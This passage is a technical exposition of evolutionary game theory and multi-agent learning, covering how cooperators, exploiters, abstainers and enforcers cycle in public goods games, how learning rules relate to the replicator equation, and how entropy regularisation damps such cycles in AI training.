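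Abstainers spread among exploiters because abstaining earns 1 and exploiting other exploiters earns 0. Once most agents abstain, the few who still participate are in very small groups. In a group of two, a contribution of 1 grows to 3 and returns 1.5 to the contributor, more than the agent put in. Cooperators can therefore spread among abstainers, and so can enforcers, who have nobody to fine at this stage. Enforcers enter after the exploiters have gone, so they never need to invade a population of exploiters.

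New strategies appear so rarely in this model that each newcomer either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives. The result thus depends on the chance that a single newcomer takes over a population of 100:

- An abstainer takes over from exploiters with a probability of 0.25.
- A cooperator or an enforcer takes over from abstainers with a probability of 0.07 each.
- An exploiter takes over from cooperators with a probability of 0.08.
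- A cooperator takes over from enforcers with a probability of only 0.01, which is what pure chance gives any one of 100 agents with equal earnings.

Because the last step is so slow, the population spends most of its time dominated by enforcers. The long-run shares were 72 per cent enforcers, 14 per cent cooperators, 9 per cent abstainers and 5 per cent exploiters. The fines and costs were the same as in the compulsory game, where exploiters took over the whole population.

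Opting out produces a cycle even without enforcement. Christoph Hauert and three co-authors described one in 2002, in which cooperators give way to exploiters, exploiters to abstainers and abstainers to cooperators. With the 2007 parameters and no enforcers, the long-run shares of these three groups were 39, 13 and 48 per cent respectively. When enforcers are added, the population stays at one point in the cycle for a long time, until cooperators happen to drift to high numbers and exploiters invade.

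When enforcers also fined abstainers at the full rate, the enforcers' long-run share fell from 72 to 40 per cent. A lone enforcer among abstainers now had to fine everyone around it, and its chance of taking over dropped from 0.07 to 0.005.

The result depends on the population being finite. Cooperators and enforcers earn the same when there are no exploiters, so the replicator equation gives no direction of change between them, which is why Hauert and colleagues call the infinite-population version inconclusive. In *Punishing and Abstaining for Public Goods*, Brandt and Sigmund (2005) had already questioned an earlier claim that the option to abstain makes punishment succeed permanently. The 2007 result therefore describes how often chance moves a population from one state to the next, and it doesn't establish whether a deterministic cycle would settle or widen.

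### Paying for enforcement in advance

Enforcers can also commit their money before they know whether anyone will exploit. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, call this pool punishment and compare it to paying for a police force. Peer punishers instead punish exploiters themselves, after the fact. In terms of the bounty model, a peer punisher pays only a cost k per fine, while a pool punisher pays only a standing cost s.

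They kept the option to abstain but divided each contribution among the other members of the group only. Contributing then never pays for itself, even in a group of two, which removes a possible objection to the earlier result. In simulations, groups of five came from a population of 100, the pot tripled, and fines and enforcement costs were both 0.7. For a limiting case they also derived the long-run shares exactly:

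| | cooperators | exploiters | abstainers | enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool punishment of exploiters only | 29% | 29% | 29% | 14% |
| pool punishment of exploiters and cooperators | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| peer punishment, either version | 2% | 2% | 2% | 94% |

The first row is the clearest published case of a cycle that includes policing and in which payoff differences drive every step. Pool punishers contribute to the punishment pool even when there is nobody to fine, so cooperators displace them quickly, without relying on drift. Exploiters then displace cooperators, abstainers displace exploiters, and cooperators or enforcers displace abstainers.

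In the second row, pool punishers also fine second-order free riders, the cooperators who don't pay into the fund, and the cycle ends. These fines are practical because everyone can see who has paid. Peer punishers can recognise a second-order free rider only when there is an exploiter to fine, so fining such cooperators makes little difference under peer punishment. When the two kinds of enforcer compete, pool punishers win if anyone penalises second-order free riding, and otherwise peer punishers win. The fund is more stable but lowers average income, because its members keep paying even when nobody exploits. If participation is compulsory, only exploiters survive under either system.

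Penalties against second-order free riders don't guarantee that enforcement emerges. In *The evolution of punishing institutions*, Salahshour (2020) let both contributors and exploiters pay into punishment funds, with part of each fund reserved for punishing members of their own side who didn't pay. Groups had nine members, and nobody could opt out of the game. In a well-mixed population, three states were stable as long as the pot's growth factor was below the group size: everyone exploits without punishing, everyone exploits and punishes, or everyone cooperates and punishes. The population settles into one of these states, depending on its starting mixture, and doesn't cycle.

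### Taxes, neighbours and separate inspectors

A tax comes closest to the bounty model because it pays enforcers with other agents' money. In *Supporting punishment via taxation in a structured population*, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2023) placed agents on a square grid, where each one plays in groups of five with its neighbours. Every group member pays a tax, and the enforcers in the group divide the proceeds. They also included exploiters who punish other exploiters, and ran 14,641 combinations of four parameters.

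Cyclic dominance appeared, for instance, when enforcement cost 1, the tax was 0.2, the fine was 0.9 and the pot grew by a factor of 3.2. Five taxpayers paying 0.2 each raise a total of 1, which exactly covers the costs of the only enforcer in a group. Two enforcers in the same group recover only half their costs, so cooperators have an advantage over them. The simulation started from solid blocks of cooperators, exploiters and enforcers, and where all three met, the boundaries wound into rotating spirals that spread across the grid. An earlier study of the same payoffs in a well-mixed population had found no three-way cycle, only pairs of similar strategies. The grid helps enforcers because those in a cluster benefit from each other's contributions, unlike a lone enforcer among exploiters.

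In the simulations, a cycle could also reverse the effect of an intervention. At a fine of 0.9, lowering the pot's growth factor first drove cooperators extinct, as expected, but lowering it further brought back cooperation and the three-way cycle. Within the cycle, a lower factor helps exploiters against cooperators, but most of the benefit goes to the enforcers, who displace exploiters. When the tax was higher than the cost of enforcement, enforcers could take over completely in most of the parameter range, because they earned more from policing than they spent on it and cooperators gained nothing by leaving it to others.

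According to *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions*, second-order free riders can also disappear without a tax when agents interact with neighbours or over a network. This helps cooperation, but it removes one of the three steps of the cycle.

Enforcement can also be a separate job. Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Punishment in Social Dilemma with Environmental Feedback*, modelled one population that plays the public goods game and another that only inspects it. Let x be the share of players who cooperate and y the share of inspectors who punish. Their equations have the form

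x′ = x (1 − x) (βy − d),

y′ = y (1 − y) [δ₁ x + (δ₂ − α)(1 − x)],

where β is the fine, d the net cost of contributing and α the cost of punishing. The remaining terms, δ₁ and δ₂, are what an inspector gains from having chosen to punish when the player it watches turns out to cooperate or to exploit. If δ₁ is positive and δ₂ exceeds α, everyone eventually cooperates and every inspector punishes.

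A cycle requires δ₂ > α and δ₁ < 0. Punishing then benefits inspectors while exploitation is common and harms them once it is rare, so inspectors relax, exploitation returns, and inspectors become strict again. These equations have a conserved quantity, so the population moves on closed orbits, with swings that stay the same size. Because inspectors compete only with other inspectors, the condition on δ₂ is the bounty condition without the terms for what agents give up by cooperating, which makes it easier to meet. An AI developer that trains monitoring agents separately from the agents they monitor would have this structure.

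### Retaliation instead of fines

When agents meet repeatedly, they can punish a partner by refusing to cooperate next time. Punishing this way raises their own payoff in that round, because they keep what they would have given up to cooperate. The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two agents choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. The cooperator always cooperates, and the exploiter always defects. The closest thing to an enforcer is tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

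*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) uses payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. If each round has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, tit for tat averages 0.9 per round against a defector, because it gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round. Two defectors average 1 each. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors does slightly worse than they do, so even here defection is stable in an infinite population.

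But the barrier is very low. Two tit-for-tat players average 3 against each other. In a population of 20, three of them earn about 1.12 on average, compared with 1.05 for the defectors, and chance can easily turn one tit-for-tat player into three. In the bounty model with no bounty, by contrast, enforcers would have to make up 45 per cent of a population shared with exploiters before they earned more than the exploiters.

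Tit for tat and always cooperate earn the same when there are no defectors, so the population drifts between them until there are enough unconditional cooperators for defectors to invade. In 2005 Lorens Imhof, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak added the assumption that tit for tat carries a small complexity cost. This cost plays the role of s, so unconditional cooperators earn more than tit for tat and displace it. The population then moves from defection to tit for tat to unconditional cooperation and back, which García and Traulsen describe as a good illustration of such cycles.

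They caution against using it to explain why cooperation evolved. Two of the three strategies cooperate, which favours cooperation even before selection begins. When they included every strategy that responds to the partner's last move, cooperation became somewhat less common. Some strategies that modellers would normally leave out, such as cooperating once and then always defecting, became about as common as always defecting.

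### When exploiters punish too

The same objection applies more strongly to models of fines. Most of these models let only cooperators impose fines and only exploiters receive them. Yet in laboratory experiments, people who contribute little sometimes pay to punish those who contribute a lot, which researchers call antisocial punishment. In the bounty model, if exploiters fined each enforcer they met, the minimum bounty would rise by the amount of the fine.

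Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, removed the restriction on who can punish whom. Each agent cooperates, exploits or abstains, and decides separately whether to punish cooperators, exploiters and abstainers, which makes 24 strategies. Cooperation averaged 34 per cent without punishment and 87 per cent when only cooperators could punish exploiters, over 100,000 randomly chosen sets of parameters. It fell back to 34 per cent with all 24 strategies.

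Opting out closes the cycle only because cooperators and enforcers can spread among abstainers. The main obstacle was abstainers who punish cooperators, because they prevent that spread. Exploiters can likewise protect themselves against abstainers by punishing them. The population still moves among cooperating, exploiting and abstaining, but all three groups now use punishment to avoid being replaced, and cooperators get no special benefit from it. In the compulsory game, exploiters who punish cooperators were always the most common type.

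Two online experiments by Rand and Nowak gave preliminary support to the role of abstainers. People who chose the fixed income when it was offered contributed less in a compulsory game, and they punished high contributors more.

In *Leaving the loners alone*, García and Traulsen (2012) replied that the result depends on whether abstainers can punish and be punished. If they can do neither, 9 of the 24 strategies remain, including exploiters who punish cooperators. Their 2025 article justifies this restriction on the grounds that agents who take no part in a project may be unable to see who contributed. It also compares the strategy sets in a population of 100, with groups of five and fines that reduce the punisher's payoff as much as the target's. Under strong selection, cooperation reached the same level with 4 strategies as with 9, and collapsed only with all 24.

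This reply holds when agents rarely try new strategies. Hauser, Nowak and Rand, in *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics*, examined populations in which agents often switch strategies at random. Random switching produces as many agents who punish cooperators as agents who punish exploiters, so the two effects cancel. Even when abstainers were exempt from punishment, punishment reduced cooperation in the limit of very frequent switching. This matters for AI training because methods that keep agents exploring also keep unprofitable behaviours in use.

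Antisocial punishment can also take the form of a fund. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) let agents finance a fund against exploiters, a fund against cooperators, both or neither. With populations of 50 and groups of five, they found four interlocking cycles, two of which include exploiters who finance the fund against cooperators. These exploiters were never common for long, but they lowered cooperation by about 6 per cent by speeding up its collapse.

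The cycles disappeared when agents could see which funds existed before deciding whether to contribute. The population then settled into a stable mixture of two types: supporters, who pay into the fund against exploiters, and opportunists, who contribute to the project only if that fund exists. In a group of n, the opportunists' share is

x* = [γ / (mc − c)]^(1/(n − 1)),

where γ is the cost of supporting the fund, c the contribution and m the factor by which contributions grow. With γ = 0.7, c = 1, m = 3 and n = 5, opportunists make up 77 per cent of the population and supporters 23 per cent. About 73 per cent of groups then contain at least one supporter, which is enough for everyone in the group to cooperate. This works in a compulsory game too. Opportunists are second-order free riders, but they don't open the door to exploiters, because they stop contributing as soon as enforcement disappears.

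*The social benefits of “anti-social” punishment* shows that even punishing cooperators can help to sustain cooperation, if conditional cooperators punish those who cooperate unconditionally. Like a fine for second-order free riding, this discourages the kind of agent that exploiters can most easily invade.

### What a training environment would have to reward

For AI agents, the designers of a training environment decide most of these payoffs. For a cycle to occur, they must score each agent on its own results. If every agent in the pool receives the same team score, selection cannot favor one strategy over another. Exploiters must also score higher than cooperators wherever nobody enforces, a condition designers can easily create by accident in any system with shared resources.

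Policing must also take ongoing effort that an agent can avoid. In the computing pool, an agent might spend time checking logs for idle users. If a central service does the checking for them, cooperators and enforcers get the same reward in quiet periods, and only chance moves the population from one to the other. If the service also reports agents that never enforce, and the operator lowers their scores for it, the population can stay with enforcement permanently.

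The hardest step of the cycle to build into training is the one that leads away from exploitation. If agents can penalise exploiters but only lose reward by doing so, the environment lacks this step, and training would be expected to lead to exploitation and stay there. Designers could add an explicit reward for catching exploiters, an option to work alone for a modest but safe reward, or repeated encounters in which agents recognise their partners. Suppose an agent uses one minute of computing time on upkeep per encounter, and an enforcer uses another 0.2 minutes on monitoring and 0.3 on each penalty. The enforcer would need to receive more than 1.5 minutes for every exploiter it catches to gain more time than it uses.

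Where those minutes come from affects the type of cycle. If the operator confiscates them from the exploiter and gives them to the enforcer, the replicator equation gives widening swings. If the company adds enough time of its own, the three strategies can coexist. Designers must also decide who may use the penalty action. Giving it to every agent is simplest but lets exploiters penalise enforcers. Restricting it to agents that have done their upkeep would bring the environment closer to the models in which policing succeeds.

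## The view that learning agents cycle as populations do

The argument that learning agents cycle as populations do is that several standard learning rules become the replicator equation, or a close relative of it, when each update is small. The probabilities in an agent's policy then change in the same way as the shares of strategies in a population. The theorems behind this view concern games in general, and nobody has used them to make an argument about cooperators, exploiters and enforcers.

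### From adding up payoffs to the replicator equation

The connection is exact for a rule called exponential weights. The agent keeps a running total yᵢ of what each action would have earned so far and applies softmax to the totals:

xᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ).

Taking logarithms gives ln xᵢ = yᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(yⱼ). Each total grows at a rate equal to the action's current payoff, so yᵢ′ = uᵢ. Differentiating the logarithm of the sum produces an average of the payoffs, weighted by the probabilities, and the result is

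xᵢ′ / xᵢ = uᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼuⱼ = uᵢ − ū.

This is the replicator equation, with probabilities in place of shares.

A computer has to make the change in steps. It multiplies each probability by exp(ηuᵢ), where η is the step size, and rescales the results to add up to one. For the earlier mixture of 50 per cent rock, 30 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors, where the payoffs were −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2, one step of size 0.1 gives 0.495, 0.309 and 0.196. The replicator equation gave the same figures after a tenth of a unit of time.

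Exponential weights needs to know what every action would have earned, including those the agent didn't take. Cross's learning rule uses only the reward the agent actually received. After an action pays u, a number between 0 and 1, the agent moves its policy a fraction αu of the way towards always taking that action. The action's probability rises by αu(1 − x), and every other action loses a fraction αu of its probability. The expected change in the probability of action i, averaged over the actions the agent might take, is then

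α xᵢuᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − α xᵢ Σ xⱼuⱼ = α xᵢ(uᵢ − ū),

where the sum runs over all actions except i. The expected step thus follows the replicator equation even though each individual step is random.

Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved in 1997 that the randomness averages out. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), they showed that the learning process converges to the solution of the replicator equation over any fixed, finite stretch of time as the step size α approaches zero. Because the result covers only finite stretches, it supports a prediction about the first ten rounds of a cycle if the steps are small enough, but not about the long-run behavior of a learner with a given step size.

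*Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation*, by Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield, derives the same replicator equation, in its form for separate learners, from agents that store the rewards of their past actions without forgetting, play many rounds between updates and choose by softmax. Forgetting adds a term that pushes the action probabilities towards equality, much as entropy regularisation does. Plain policy gradient on softmax scores matches the replicator equation less closely, because it changes the probabilities of rare actions more slowly than the equation does.

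### Learners that keep coming back

Exponential weights belongs to a larger family called follow the regularised leader. The "leader" is the action with the highest total so far. An agent that always followed it would jump from one action to another, so the rule has the agent choose the probabilities that maximise

Σ xᵢyᵢ − h(x),

where h is a penalty on concentrated policies. If h is Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ, the solution is softmax and the agent follows the replicator equation. If h is half the sum of the squared probabilities, the agent can drop an action completely and take it up again later, when its total has recovered. Despite the name, this penalty doesn't damp a cycle in the way that entropy regularisation might, because it applies once to the accumulated total and not to the reward at every moment.

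Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, studied two such learners playing a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. They proved that if the game has an interior equilibrium, meaning one in which both players use all their actions, then from almost every starting point the two policies never settle and return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. The result holds even if the players use different penalties, and it extends to networks of players in which every linked pair plays a zero-sum game.

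Standard rock-paper-scissors under the replicator equation shows why. The sum of the logarithms of one agent's three probabilities changes at a rate of minus three times that agent's average payoff. The other agent's payoff is the exact opposite, so the two changes cancel and the product of all six probabilities stays constant. Each agent's three probabilities multiply to at most 1/27, so the other agent's product can't fall below a fixed positive value, and no probability in either policy can approach zero.

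The second ingredient is a conserved volume. A small patch of possible starting states, described by the differences between each agent's totals, changes shape as the agents learn but keeps the same volume. Since the patch also stays within a bounded region, it must eventually overlap places it has already been. Henri Poincaré proved this in 1890 while studying the motion of three bodies under gravity.

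Policing games are not usually zero-sum, but the bounty model from the previous section is equivalent to a zero-sum game when the fine f equals r − k, which is also when a population follows closed orbits. Two separately trained agents would then also keep returning to their starting mixture of cooperating, exploiting and enforcing. The theorem does not cover other bounties.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that in zero-sum games without an interior equilibrium, learners abandon the actions that appear in no equilibrium and keep moving among the rest. The learners settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomises in it.

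Agents can keep cycling while each one gets good results. A learner's regret is how far its average payoff falls short of what the best single action would have earned. With three actions and softmax, regret after time t is at most (ln 3)/t, or about 0.001 after 1,000 units of time. A developer who checks only average reward would see nothing wrong. Garrido-Merchán makes a similar point about training logs, in which the current policy's win rate against its current opponent stays flat while both policies cycle.

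### Why finite steps spiral outwards

The policies follow closed orbits only when the steps are infinitely small. Near the centre of standard rock-paper-scissors, an update of exponential weights moves the learners at right angles to the line that joins them to the centre. The length of the move is η/√3 times their distance from it. By Pythagoras, each step multiplies the distance by

√(1 + η²/3).

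With a step of 0.1 the factor is 1.00167, so the distance doubles in about 420 steps, or roughly four turns around the centre at about 109 steps each. With a step of 0.01, doubling takes about 42,000 steps, or 38 turns. Smaller steps therefore slow the spiral but can't reverse it.

Garrido-Merchán ran two learners with a step size of 0.1. One started with probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 for the three actions, and the other with 0.35, 0.4 and 0.25. He measured each learner's distance from the centre by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The sum of the two divergences rose from 0.036 to 1.20 in 2,000 steps. It would be about 2.2 if each learner always played a single action. Plain gradient ascent also moves agents away from equilibrium. When one agent adjusts a number x to raise the product xy and another adjusts y to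 lower it, each step of size 0.1 increases their distance from equilibrium by 0.5 per cent.

Finite steps can also turn a stable mixture into an unstable one. When a policy trains against its current copy in a symmetric cyclic game with gain g and loss l, the replicator equation pulls it towards the mixture at a rate of (g − l)/6 per unit of time, while finite steps of size η push it outwards at a rate of about η(g + l)²/24. With a gain of 1.1, a loss of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the pull is 0.0167 and the push is 0.0184, so the policy spirals outwards although the replicator equation predicts coexistence. For these payoffs, the push exceeds the pull whenever the step size is above about 0.09.

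This favours the view that learning agents cycle during training, because any error from the size of the steps widens the swings. It also means the regular orbits of the recurrence theorem are unlikely to last in an actual training run.

### Two learners are not one population

A policy that trains against its current copy faces payoffs that depend on its own probabilities, just as payoffs in a population depend on the shares of its strategies. This analogy between learning and evolution fails for two agents with separate policies, because the payoffs each one faces depend only on what the other does.

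When both agents start near the mixture in the symmetric game, the sum of their deviations from it follows the equations for a single population, and the difference between them follows the same equations with every sign reversed. With a gain of 2 and a loss of 1, which gives stable coexistence in a population, each cycle around the mixture shrinks the sum by a factor of about 3.4 and increases the difference by the same factor. Two agents that start exactly alike would therefore settle at the mixture, but any initial difference grows and carries them away from it.

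Changing the payoffs can't give separate learners an attracting mixture, because their dynamics conserve volume in every game of this kind. An attracting mixture would draw a whole patch of nearby states into a single point, shrinking its volume to zero. The volume could shrink only if an agent's current policy affected the relative payoffs of its own actions, which it doesn't when the learners are separate. Coexistence, meaning a stable mixture within each policy, is therefore possible for a population or for one shared policy, but not for separate learners who follow these rules without further damping.

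The swings can still grow longer and longer, because a patch can keep its volume while stretching in one direction and thinning in others. Separate learners therefore cannot reach the population outcome that a designer would probably prefer.

The loss may take a long time to show in a large pool. If N separate learners meet at random, a similar calculation shows that the average policy still approaches the mixture at the population's rate, while differences between individual policies grow N − 1 times more slowly than in a pair. With a gain of 2 and a loss of 1, these differences double about every 1,240 units of time in a pool of 300 agents and about every 4 units in a pair. An operator who looked only at the pool's average behaviour would see it settle while individual agents slowly drifted towards different strategies.

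### Chaos between two learners

The joint state of two agents with three actions each has four dimensions, which allows behaviour that a population with three strategies can't show. Sato and colleagues simulated two perfect-memory learners in rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and varied each agent's payoff for a tie.

When ties scored zero for both agents, the policies followed regular, repeating patterns. When a tie gave one agent 0.5 and the other −0.5, the game was still zero-sum, but some starting points led to chaos, where tiny differences between two runs grew exponentially. For the three chaotic starting points listed, these differences doubled about every 17 to 26 units of time, or roughly every two turns around the mixture. Other starting points in the same game still gave regular motion. The recurrence theorem holds in both cases, so a pair of learners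 is certain to return near its starting point but can still be practically impossible to predict.

If the game isn't zero-sum, the learners' behavior depends on the sign of the sum of the two tie payments. When the sum is negative, a tie is closer to a loss than to a win, on average across the two players. The learners then approach a heteroclinic cycle in which they take turns winning. One plays scissors against paper, the loser switches to rock, the new loser switches to paper, and so on through six combinations. When the sum is positive, the policies still come close to pure actions and stay there for longer and longer, but they visit the combinations in an irregular order.

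A population with the first set of payoffs would settle at the mixture. With the second, it would swing between the corners in a fixed order. Separate learners instead cycle or behave chaotically, so this evidence supports the claim that their strategies keep changing more than it supports a detailed forecast from the population model.

### Which cycles are stable

Two papers from 2026 show how far such cycles depend on the learning rule and on the exact rewards. In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) compare the replicator equation, under which play changes smoothly, with best-reply dynamics, under which play changes abruptly as each player responds optimally to the others' accumulated play. They prove that, for any number of players, a repeating sequence of action combinations is stable under one exactly when it is stable under the other.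 A sequence is stable if all learners in some region of starting points follow it and end up with the same pattern of relative lengths of stay at each combination.

They also give a test for stability that runs in time polynomial in the size of the game and the length of the sequence. Under best-reply dynamics, the totals change linearly between switches, so a matrix converts the totals at the start of one round into the totals at the start of the next. The sequence is stable if the matrix has one real eigenvalue larger in magnitude than all the others, and if the totals given by its eigenvector produce the intended switches in the intended order. Biggar and Papadimitriou use the conservation of volume to show that this eigenvalue always exceeds 1, which means that the stays lengthen from round to round.

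The six-step cycle in rock-paper-scissors makes a convenient example. Let a win pay g, a tie nothing and a loss −l. Working out when each total overtakes the next gives an equation for the ratio m between one stay and the stay before it:

(g + l)m³ − gm² + lm − (g + l) = 0.

For g = 2 and l = 1, the real solution is about 1.14 and the two complex solutions are smaller in magnitude, so the cycle is stable. Each stay is 14 per cent longer than the last, and each full round takes about 2.2 times as long as the one before. For g = 1 and l = 2, the real solution is about 0.88 and the complex solutions are larger in magnitude, so the cycle is unstable. These results agree with Sato and colleagues' simulations.

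Sometimes the test is unnecessary. Biggar and Papadimitriou draw a preference graph, with a point for each combination of actions and an arrow wherever one player could switch without lowering its payoff. If a cycle in this graph has more than four steps and no arrow leads out of it, the cycle is stable regardless of the sizes of the payoffs. The rock-paper-scissors cycle doesn't meet the second condition, because a loser can also improve its payoff by switching to a tie, which is outside the cycle.

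Cycles of four steps are a special case that arises when two players have two options each, as in the earlier model of players and inspectors. They lead to the same closed orbits instead of a single stable pattern. Finite learning steps would probably widen those orbits.

In *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) ask how much can be predicted from the arrows of the preference graph alone, which record which outcomes each player prefers but not by how much. For a broad class of follow-the-regularised-leader rules, they find that any set of policies that attracts all nearby learners must be closed in the preference graph, meaning that no player can profitably switch from a combination of pure actions inside the set to one outside it. If the set consists of all the policies available to the players when they are limited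 to certain actions, being closed is also enough for it to attract all nearby learners.

Universal exploitation is closed in this sense when enforcers receive no bounty and agents meet only once. It therefore attracts learners that start near it, just as it attracts populations, whatever the exact payoffs.

For other sets, the arrows alone don't determine whether learners stay close. Abbadi and colleagues construct a three-player game with a closed set of outcomes that learners drift away from even when they start close to it. Rock-paper-scissors is a simpler example of why payoff sizes matter. Players rank a win above a tie and a tie above a loss both when g is 2 and l is 1 and when g is 1 and l is 2, but the six-step cycle is stable only in the first case.

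Abbadi and colleagues point out that this matters for anyone who turns a ranking of outcomes into numerical rewards. A developer might specify that enforcing should beat exploiting, exploiting should beat cooperating, and cooperating should beat enforcing when nobody exploits. Different rewards can fit that description but produce different long-run behaviour.

### Agents that remember past moves

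The learners considered so far use the same probabilities in every round, but an enforcer that retaliates needs to remember what its partner did. In *Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium*, Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2023) gave agents a separate set of probabilities for each history they could remember. Rock-paper-scissors with a memory of one round has nine such histories, so describing an agent's policy takes 18 numbers.

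They extended the replicator equation and a form of gradient ascent to these agents and proved that the two coincide in the limit of small steps. In this form, the update to each probability is proportional to its current value. The link between learning and evolution therefore holds for agents that respond to the past, as long as they learn slowly compared with the pace of the game.

Memory of past rounds made the agents' swings wider. Fujimoto and colleagues first analysed matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Memoryless agents in this game would follow closed orbits. Agents with memory have a separate probability of making each choice for every history they remember. Close to the equilibrium, these probabilities circle almost independently, but a more accurate approximation shows that they influence one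 another. In simulations, this influence carried the agents away from the equilibrium.

Simulations of rock-paper-scissors and a four-action version of it gave the same result. The policies moved away from the equilibrium and spent longer and longer near the edges, which Fujimoto and colleagues identify as an approach to heteroclinic cycles. They also compared two runs of matching pennies that differed in one starting probability, which was 0.8 in one run and 0.801 in the other. The runs were almost identical up to time 320 and very different by time 420. Fujimoto and colleagues proved the link between the two learning rules, but their findings about divergence come from approximations and simulations.

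The agents in those experiments all had equally long memories. In a follow-up, *Memory Asymmetry Creates Heteroclinic Orbits to Nash Equilibrium in Learning*, Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2023) let one agent remember more than the other, and the policies converged to equilibrium. The agent with the longer memory learns to exploit its opponent's departures from equilibrium, so the opponent does best to play the equilibrium. Fujimoto and colleagues proved convergence near the equilibrium for two-action games in which one agent remembers a single round and the other remembers nothing. In simulations, the policies also converged with more actions and longer memories.

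Memory alone therefore doesn't determine whether agents cycle. Both papers deal with zero-sum games, where retaliation can't restore cooperation that benefits both sides, so their results don't transfer directly to enforcers that use strategies such as tit for tat.

### What the case assumes

The strongest theorems apply to agents that know the exact expected payoff of each action against the other agents' current policies, and that learn continuously or in very small steps. The policies must also be tabular, meaning they have a separate adjustable number for every action, or for every action after each remembered history.

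Relaxing the assumption of infinitely small steps tends to strengthen the case for cycling, because finite steps push learners away from the equilibrium. The assumption that policies are tabular is harder to drop. The proofs that volume is conserved rely on a tabular policy having separate numbers for each situation, so they don't carry over to a neural network, where the same parameters affect many situations. An update that makes a neural network agent more likely to penalise one kind of behaviour can also change how it treats another.

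Exact payoffs matter most when an agent chooses all its actions about equally often and when it almost always chooses the same one. When all probabilities in rock-paper-scissors are within one percentage point of a third, every action's expected payoff is within 0.02 of zero. An estimate from 100 encounters has a typical error of about 0.08, so chance dominates the updates. In the second case, the agent has too little data on its rare actions. If it enforces in only one encounter out of 10,000, a batch of 1,000 encounters contains no enforcement about nine times out of ten. An agent that learns only from its own actions then gets no information about whether enforcing would increase its payoff.

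## The view that training brings the mixture to rest

The learning rules discussed so far keep cycling because nothing in them damps the swings. Practical training usually does damp them, even if its designers never thought about cycles, for example by rewarding varied behaviour, keeping the policy near a reference, or training each new agent against many older ones. Research on these methods deals mostly with two-player zero-sum games, and nobody has combined the results into an argument about policing.

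### How strongly an entropy reward damps the cycle

The entropy of a policy is −Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ. It is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. Entropy regularisation adds τ times this quantity to the reward, which changes the effective payoff of action i from uᵢ to uᵢ − τ ln xᵢ. Rare actions therefore receive a bonus. With τ = 0.1, an action with a probability of 1 per cent gains about 0.46, and an action with a probability of 90 per cent gains about 0.01. The replicator equation becomes

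xᵢ′ = xᵢ [uᵢ − ū − τ (ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ)].

Take the symmetric game with gain g and loss l, and let p be an action's small deviation from one third. Its logarithm is then approximately ln(1/3) + 3p, while the average of the logarithms stays the same to first order. Multiplied by xᵢ, which is about one third, the new term comes to −τp. Every deviation thus shrinks at an additional rate τ, and the eigenvalues at the mixture become

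(l − g)/6 − τ ± i (l + g)/(2√3).

The mixture is stable when τ > (l − g)/6. For a gain g of 1 and a loss l of 2, the threshold is 1/6. Because τ has the same units as the payoffs, a developer who multiplies all rewards by ten also raises the threshold tenfold.

An agent that gradually forgets its past payoffs follows the same equation. If each running total yᵢ changes at the rate uᵢ − τyᵢ, softmax turns the forgetting term into the entropy term above. At the threshold τ = 1/6, the agent forgets half of what it has accumulated in about 4.2 units of time, a little over half of one turn around the mixture. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* reports that learning without memory loss preserves the volume of a patch of nearby states, while memory loss makes the patch shrink. For two agents with three actions each, the volume shrinks at the rate 4τ.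 Forgetting therefore removes the conservation of volume that kept separate learners from settling at a mixture.

Two separate learners need damping of τ > |l − g|/6 to settle, because without damping either their common deviation or the difference between them grows whenever the gain g and the loss l are unequal. In a large pool, the differences grow so slowly that much less damping is enough. With 300 learners, a gain of 2 and a loss of 1, τ only has to exceed about 0.0006.

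Learning in steps of size η pushes the policy outwards, which raises the threshold to approximately

τ > (l − g)/6 + η (l + g)²/24.

In standard rock-paper-scissors with a step size of η = 0.1, an entropy weight of about 0.017 is enough to stop the outward spiral. When a win adds 1 and a loss subtracts 2, the same step size raises the required weight from 0.167 to 0.204.

In simulations, modest damping can end the cycle. In *Hamiltonian of polymatrix zero-sum games* (2025), two rock-paper-scissors players start with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for the three moves. They cycle under the undamped learning rule, but converge to probabilities of one third each when the damping parameter is 0.15. Three-player matching pennies also converges when the parameter is 0.1.

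### Below the threshold

When τ is positive but too small, the policy can't settle at the mixture, and the bonus for rare actions keeps it from getting ever closer to the triangle's edges. The symmetric game has no other rest point inside the triangle, so the policy must approach a closed orbit.

The size of this orbit follows from what happens near the corners. For an action with a small probability s, write L = ln(1/s). While the action is losing ground, L grows at the rate l − τL. While it is recovering, L falls at the rate g + τL. If each stay at a corner is as long as the last, its length T and the lowest probability s in the cycle are approximately

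T = ln(l/g)/τ,  s = e^(−(l − g)/τ).

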